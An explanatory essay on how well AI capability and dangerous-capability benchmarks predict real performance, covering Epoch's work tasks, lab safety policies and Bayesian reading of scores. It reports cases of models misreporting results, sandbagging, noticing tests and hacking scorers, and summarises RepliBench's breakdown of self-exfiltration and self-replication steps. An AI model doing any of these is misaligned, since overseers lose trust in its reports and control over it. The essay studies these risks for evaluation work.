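In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning a research project and designing a graphic. The models had to gather background information and use the same kinds of tools as Epoch's employees. People then graded the results against a list of what they would expect from a colleague, where 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to a model.

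Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in October 2026, averaging 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or revised all the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs never reached an answer. It presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An automatic check of whether the experiment had run and produced a report would have missed this mistake.

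Epoch repeated the test in November with newer versions, and again none of the six models met its standard on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking a model to check its own results may not help much.

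The index sometimes reflects such differences. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, which had tied on Epoch's work tasks. A single pair of models is weak evidence of how often benchmark scores fail to match performance on real work. The 17-point gap also comes from tasks at one organization, and a company that mostly needed mathematics might rank the models differently.

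Epoch's way of choosing tasks makes AI look worse than it otherwise would. Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. A test that drops each task once a model can do it will always show models failing, much as an adversarial set does. In November, two Claude models also did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center, though still below the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

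### AI at work in the companies that build it

AI companies now rely on AI for much of their research. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated in early 2026 that AI had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. Research also involves choosing questions and waiting for experiments to run. If engineering were half the work and nothing else had changed, making it 1.6 times as fast would make the whole process about 23% faster.

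METR has since looked for this effect inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public can't see it. Newsroom America reports the conclusion as a possible doubling of the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR acknowledges that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. A speed-up also doesn't show that models work alone, since people may still be choosing the tasks and correcting the results.

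Internal data from OpenAI and Google suggest that models manage shorter tasks in daily work than on METR's tests. The commentator Naam (2026) compared these data with horizons based on benchmarks in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are rough because METR had not measured all the models, so Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from Epoch's index.

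Part of that gap may arise because employees know their own code. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained its software. If the same applied at OpenAI and Google, other causes, including the messier nature of real work, would account for the remaining factor of about two to eight. Kwa and colleagues had found that models did worse on messy tasks, such as those without clear feedback. But performance on messy and tidy tasks had improved at similar rates, so models may be behind on real work without falling further behind.

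### Testing whether a model could copy itself

*RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from AISI, tests skills that a model would need to copy itself and keep the copies running. Letting a model attempt the whole process would be dangerous, so the researchers divided it into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of its developer's systems, starting the copy on another machine, and keeping it running for a long time. The benchmark has 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families.

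Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models tested. It had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine when only the hardest version of each task counted. Models could rent servers, write programs that spread by themselves and copy model weights protected by simple security. They struggled with the identity checks that many companies require of new customers, and with setting up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

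Succeeding at least once in ten attempts is a low bar for some of these steps, since a model with a 6.7% chance on each attempt would meet it half the time. That model would get through four steps about 6% of the time with ten attempts at each, but only about once in 50,000 tries with a single attempt at each. A model can try again if a server fails to start, but a failed attempt to steal weights might alert the developer and end the effort.

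A low score is just as hard to interpret. A model that can't pass an identity check might pay or persuade a person to complete it. The published scores are also for models from early 2025, before METR's horizon estimates rose from under two hours to about a work week.

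## How much a high or a low score should change our minds

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, and the model then passes a test of that ability. How far the tester should raise the estimate depends on how often models with the ability pass and how often models without it pass. Shortcuts let more models pass without the ability, and poor elicitation makes more models fail despite having it.

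### What a pass and a fail are worth

Bayes' rule gives the new estimate after a pass:

P(capable | pass) = P(pass | capable) × P(capable) / P(pass)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have the ability and 800 do not. On a good test, 95% of the capable models (190) and 10% of the others (80) pass. Of the 270 models that pass, 190 are capable, so a pass should raise the tester's estimate that a model is capable from 20% to 70%. Of the 730 that fail, only ten are capable, so a fail should lower the estimate to 1.4%.

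The table repeats the calculation for tests with various flaws:

| Test | Capable models that pass | Incapable models that pass | Chance of capability after a pass | Chance of capability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good test | 95% | 10% | 70% | 1.4% |
| Shortcuts | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Weak elicitation | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Shortcuts and weak elicitation | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
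| Nearly every model passes | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |

These rates are invented. Nobody knows the real ones for any dangerous capability, because measuring them would require models already known to have or lack it. But the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A pass multiplies the odds of capability by P(pass | capable)/P(pass | incapable), which is 9.5 for the good test and 1.6 for the test with shortcuts. A fail divides the odds by P(fail | incapable)/P(fail | capable), which is 18 for the good test, 8 with shortcuts and 2.25 with weak elicitation. Shortcuts therefore mostly weaken the evidence from a high score, and a model that fails despite them probably lacks the ability. Weak elicitation mostly weakens the evidence from a low score.

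The starting estimate also matters. After a pass on the test with shortcuts, someone who began at 2% should move to about 3%, and someone who began at 50% should move to about 61%. Two careful people can see the same flawed result and still disagree widely.

More tests may help. Kearns expects the errors of individual benchmarks to average out over many measurements, but this works only if the benchmarks have different flaws. A pass on another test with an unrelated shortcut would raise the estimate from 28% to 39%. If the two tests share a shortcut, the same incapable models pass both and the estimate stays at 28%. A pass on a good test would raise the estimate to 79%, about as high as six passes on tests with unrelated shortcuts.

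### Claiming success and ruling out danger

Microsoft and Alibaba used their SQuAD scores to claim success. The risk was that a system that couldn't read well would pass, and researchers designed adversarial sets and contrast sets to catch such systems. A company that tests a model for dangerous capabilities often wants to conclude that the model doesn't have them. The serious risk is then that a model that could help an attacker will fail the test.

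Concluding that a model has a capability takes much more evidence than deciding to guard against it. Suppose that, if the model has the capability, extra safeguards would prevent expected harm worth 20 times their cost. They are worth adding whenever the chance that it has the capability is above 1/20, or 5%. With the good test, the company should add them after a pass, when that chance is 70%, but not after a fail, when it is 1.4%.

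The company should make the same choices with the shortcut-ridden test, where the chance of capability is 28% after a pass and 3% after a fail. Out of every 1,000 models, it would add unnecessary safeguards to 480 instead of 80, but it would still leave only ten capable models unprotected. With weak elicitation, the chance of capability after a fail is 10%, so the company should add safeguards whatever the result. If it skipped them after a fail, it would leave 80 capable models unprotected. Someone who wanted to announce that machines read as well as people would need a probability far above 28%.

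Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI reached a similar view of the biology tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (June 2025), after reviewing what eight AI companies had published about them. They concluded that a low benchmark score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high one is "highly ambiguous". The three most common public benchmarks were VCT, LAB-Bench and WMDP, and by then leading models scored close to the top of all but VCT.

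They doubted high scores mainly because benchmarks leave out most of the complications of real work. One part of LAB-Bench, for example, plants errors in published laboratory protocols and tests whether the model can find them, but a real attacker could download the correct protocol. Many models that would be of little help to an attacker may therefore pass a test like this.

Low scores are reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get high ones. Ho and Berg note that companies often don't say how they elicited a model's abilities or whether they tried hard enough. Four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about biological tests.

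Ho and Berg found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in the stronger protections it had just adopted against that danger. These positions are consistent because a 28% chance of danger is a good reason to take precautions, even though it is too low to show that the danger is real.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted stronger protections, though it said it had not established whether the model needed them. Its policy required these protections if a model reached a capability threshold, and also if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below that threshold. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

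The protections, which Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3, include programs that monitor requests and answers and block help with weapons. More than 100 security controls also guard against theft of the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, because the weights are so large that copying them at that speed would give staff time to notice.

Anthropic later explained that, because test scores had risen, it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people who have a basic scientific background. Low scores had been the company's reason for thinking the danger was small, and the higher scores removed that reason without proving that the model was dangerous.

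### Safety policies when models pass the tests

The same thing has since happened with most of the quick biology tests. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its safety policy in February, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the biological risk is low, but the passing scores are not strong evidence that the risk is high either. The company had expected that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to act. It now says the case was weak because the company itself was uncertain.

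Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied each capability level to required protections. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The newest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. It keeps capability thresholds but doesn't specify in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed one. Instead, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold. Anthropic itself publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

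This avoids tying a decision to a test that every new model passes, but it leaves more to judgment. Anthropic concedes that companies may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment. The policy requires outside review only when a model could automate or greatly speed up AI research and the public report leaves out important information. A trust that oversees the company can ask for a review at other times.

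The loss of useful tests is clearest in AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated by February 2026, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. People who work with a model every day can notice failures that an automatic scorer misses, but 16 is a small number, and employees have a stake in the answer. Anthropic acknowledged the same month that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached this threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

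By August the problem also affected a stronger model that Anthropic uses only internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements.

A company can still reach a firmer conclusion about one part of a domain than about another. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concluded that the models could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. It also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that they could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

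On 18 August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might reach the company's Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI slowed the release because it couldn't rule this out. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the threshold. OpenAI now believes that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

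Meta used a different argument to justify releasing its Code World Model, a programming model whose weights anyone can download. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* compares it with three open models that were already available. Given ten attempts at each task, Code World Model solved 25% of Cybench, and the other three solved between 17.5% and 27.5%. Meta concluded that the release would add no serious risk beyond what already existed.

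Comparing models is a sensible way to deal with shortcuts, because if all four models gain ten points from the same clue, their order stays the same. It works less well when the problem is poor elicitation. Meta gave the models only basic tools and did not test what a malicious user could achieve by retraining the model. It assumed that such a user would not be an expert in developing language models, which is risky when Meta can't take the model back.

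The argument also addresses only the risk that one release adds. If each new model is more capable than the last by a small amount, always within the margin of error, the total risk can rise a long way without any release appearing to raise it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 makes a safer comparison, with a more capable model the company had already assessed.

### Where reading tests are a poor guide

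The companies that competed on SQuAD worked hard to get high scores, so a low score was good evidence that a system couldn't do the task. A company that tests for dangerous capabilities may have to add safeguards or delay a release if the score is high. Ho and Berg point out that this gives the company an incentive to test too little or to report too low a result, and they suggest that outside testers may therefore deserve more trust. The same incentive makes weak elicitation a more serious worry than it was for reading tests. Models may also notice that they are being tested, or underperform on purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models' awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

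Shortcuts are less of a worry here than in reading comprehension benchmarks, because most current models have not trained on thousands of items from the test they take. But models can find usable clues without such training, as they did on WMDP when shown only the answer choices. A developer that trains a model on published tests, or on tasks with similar automatic scoring, also brings back the problem of models learning shortcuts in training.

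On agent tests, a shortcut may itself require a dangerous skill, as when an agent breaks into the scoring system. If testers record such a run only as a fail, they lower their estimate of the model's hacking ability on evidence that should raise it. They could instead report how often the model solved the task as intended, and separately count the unintended routes that took real skill.

### Discount the scores, act on them or wait for trials

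Some people think companies should largely discount high scores on biology tests until there is better evidence of danger. Their best argument is that the tests leave out the hardest parts of the work. Ho and Berg describe skeptics who stress hands-on skill and the difficulty of getting a well-equipped virology laboratory without attracting attention. The laboratory trial supports the skeptics, since beginners with models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than beginners without them. The history of reading tests does too, because models with high scores repeatedly failed on slightly different items.

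Discounting a high score may leave a company unprepared. Even a pass on a test with serious shortcuts raised the estimate in the example from 20% to 28%. Later models closed many of the gaps on the reading tests within a few years, and building safeguards takes months. Ho and Berg add that many people already have access to suitable laboratories, so the difficulty of getting one doesn't protect against everyone.

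The argument for acting on the scores as a precaution is that the possible harm is so large. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, warn that inadequate benchmarks and too much faith in tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes manage difficult laboratory work, but one case involving chemistry can't show how often beginners would succeed with viruses. OpenAI's experience with Astra is a better argument for acting early, because the preliminary warning turned out to be right.

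Precaution has drawbacks for ordinary users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that the model's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Two months later, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring risky work in fields such as virology, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Researchers who need fewer restrictions can apply for access to a version of the newer Fable 5.2 called Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

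Precaution can also burden the developer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

A company that keeps taking burdensome precautions against a danger it has not confirmed will be tempted to redefine the threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), expects AI companies to change a threshold or find a way around it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would rather they honor the threshold even when they think the crossing "should not count", since people in a hurry to release a model are good at finding excuses. He accepts that a company may loosen its rules on good evidence, but wants a high bar for doing so while a decision is pending. This is a strong argument for writing the rules in advance, though if the rule is a score on a flawed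 test, a company that follows it may be taking precautions against a model that reached the score only by using a shortcut.

Others would wait for trials with people before deciding, because only those trials directly measure whether a model helps. But the trials take a long time. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial and found the results ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available before it was finished.

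A trial may also provide less evidence than it appears to. Suppose there is a 20% chance that models nearly double beginners' success rate. Suppose also that a trial has a 36% chance of detecting such an effect, as Active Site's did, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. If the trial finds nothing, the chance that the effect is real falls from 20% to 0.2 × 0.64 / (0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.95), or about 14%. A fail on any of the first three tests in the table would lower it more. Active Site's trial was much better at ruling out a very large effect, which may matter most for a decision about novices.

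While the company waits for the trial, it also has to decide what to do with the model. Releasing it without extra safeguards means discounting the score until the trial ends, while holding it back or restricting it is a precaution. The company can correct either choice after the trial.

The best choice depends on how burdensome the precaution is. In the earlier example, safeguards with a burden of one unit were worth adding above a 5% chance of capability. A long pause in development might impose a burden of ten units and prevent the same 20 units of harm, so it would be worthwhile only above 50%. A pass on the test with shortcuts (a 28% chance of capability) justifies the safeguards but not the pause, while a pass on the good test (70%) justifies both. Skeptics are therefore right to demand better evidence for the most burdensome measures. Their objections are much weaker against filters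 that a company can loosen later, as Anthropic did.

### Turning the old methods into checks

Researchers can apply the methods developed for reading and inference tests to dangerous capability tests, usually at much lower cost than a laboratory trial:

| Check | How to do it | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-input baseline | Hide the question, or run an agent that does nothing | Items that a model can pass without the information or work they should require | Clues that appear only in the complete item, and whether a full model uses the clues it finds |
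| Edited item pairs | Change a detail that should change the answer, or repair the flaw in a hacking target | Models that give the same answer when it should change | Weaknesses that none of the edits touch |
| Audited transcripts | Read the record of each run, whether it passed or failed | Lookups, gamed scoring, refusals and broken tasks | Solutions memorized in training, and cheating that leaves no clear trace |
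| Proper human baseline | Give suitable people the same items, time, tools and scoring | Whether the model does better than the people it might help or replace | Whether those people could act on the model's answers |
| Validation against outcomes | Compare several models' scores with results from trials or real use | Whether higher scores go with more real help | Attackers who differ from the volunteers, and models released since |

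Running an agent that does nothing is an easy check that can find large errors in a benchmark. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven of them. In one set of airline booking tasks, agents that took no action passed 38% of the time. A scorer that checks only the final state of a database will pass a do-nothing agent whenever the correct final state is the same as the starting state. Anyone building a test of sabotage or hacking could run a do-nothing agent before testing any models.

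The LAB-Bench questions about faulty protocols would be a good place to start with edited pairs. Testers could show a model the altered and original protocols in separate runs and ask each time whether anything is wrong. A model that always reports an error would be right about every altered protocol but wrong about every original. Success on both would be better evidence that a model can recognize the error, though it might still have memorized the published version.

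Reading transcripts has its own measurement problem, because reviewers disagree about what counts as cheating. Two reviewers who each flag 10% of runs at random will agree on 82% of runs, nearly always because neither flagged the run. If two reviewers who flag runs at that rate actually agree on 90%, their agreement corrected for chance is only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Caban proposes that this corrected figure be at least 0.80 for scores that determine whether a company releases a system. In his survey of 55 papers on testing agents, 26 reported no statistic of this kind. He chose the papers to cover known problems, so the share across the field may differ.

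A human baseline should match the claim it supports. Testers need scores from beginners with internet access to show that a model gives beginners new abilities, and scores from specialists to show that it could replace a specialist. A threshold based on the baseline also has to be reachable. Ho and Berg found that Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk in one biological weapons trial was five times the average score of people with only the internet. That average was 25%, so a model would have to score 125%. This might be possible if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic had not published the range.

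Validation against outcomes is the check most directly relevant to danger, but the review by Bean and colleagues found that test makers often offer no evidence of validity. Few report uncertainty, and a score without a margin of error is hard to validate. On the 107 text-only VCT questions, for example, a model that scores 40% has a 95% interval of roughly 31% to 49%. Two models could easily be ranked in the wrong order, and a trial comparing how much they helped people might then wrongly suggest that the test was useless.

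Researchers also have to validate a test while models' scores on it still differ. Once the best models all score about the same, researchers can't check whether a higher score goes with more real help. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, including 43% of those less than two years old.

Most of these checks look for false success because that was what worried their developers. Audits can find some false failures, such as refusals, but they can miss failures caused only by poor prompting. A company that wants to rule out a danger therefore needs to vary the prompts, tools and number of attempts, and to give the model some training on similar tasks. Min and colleagues used such training to find that BERT could use word order.
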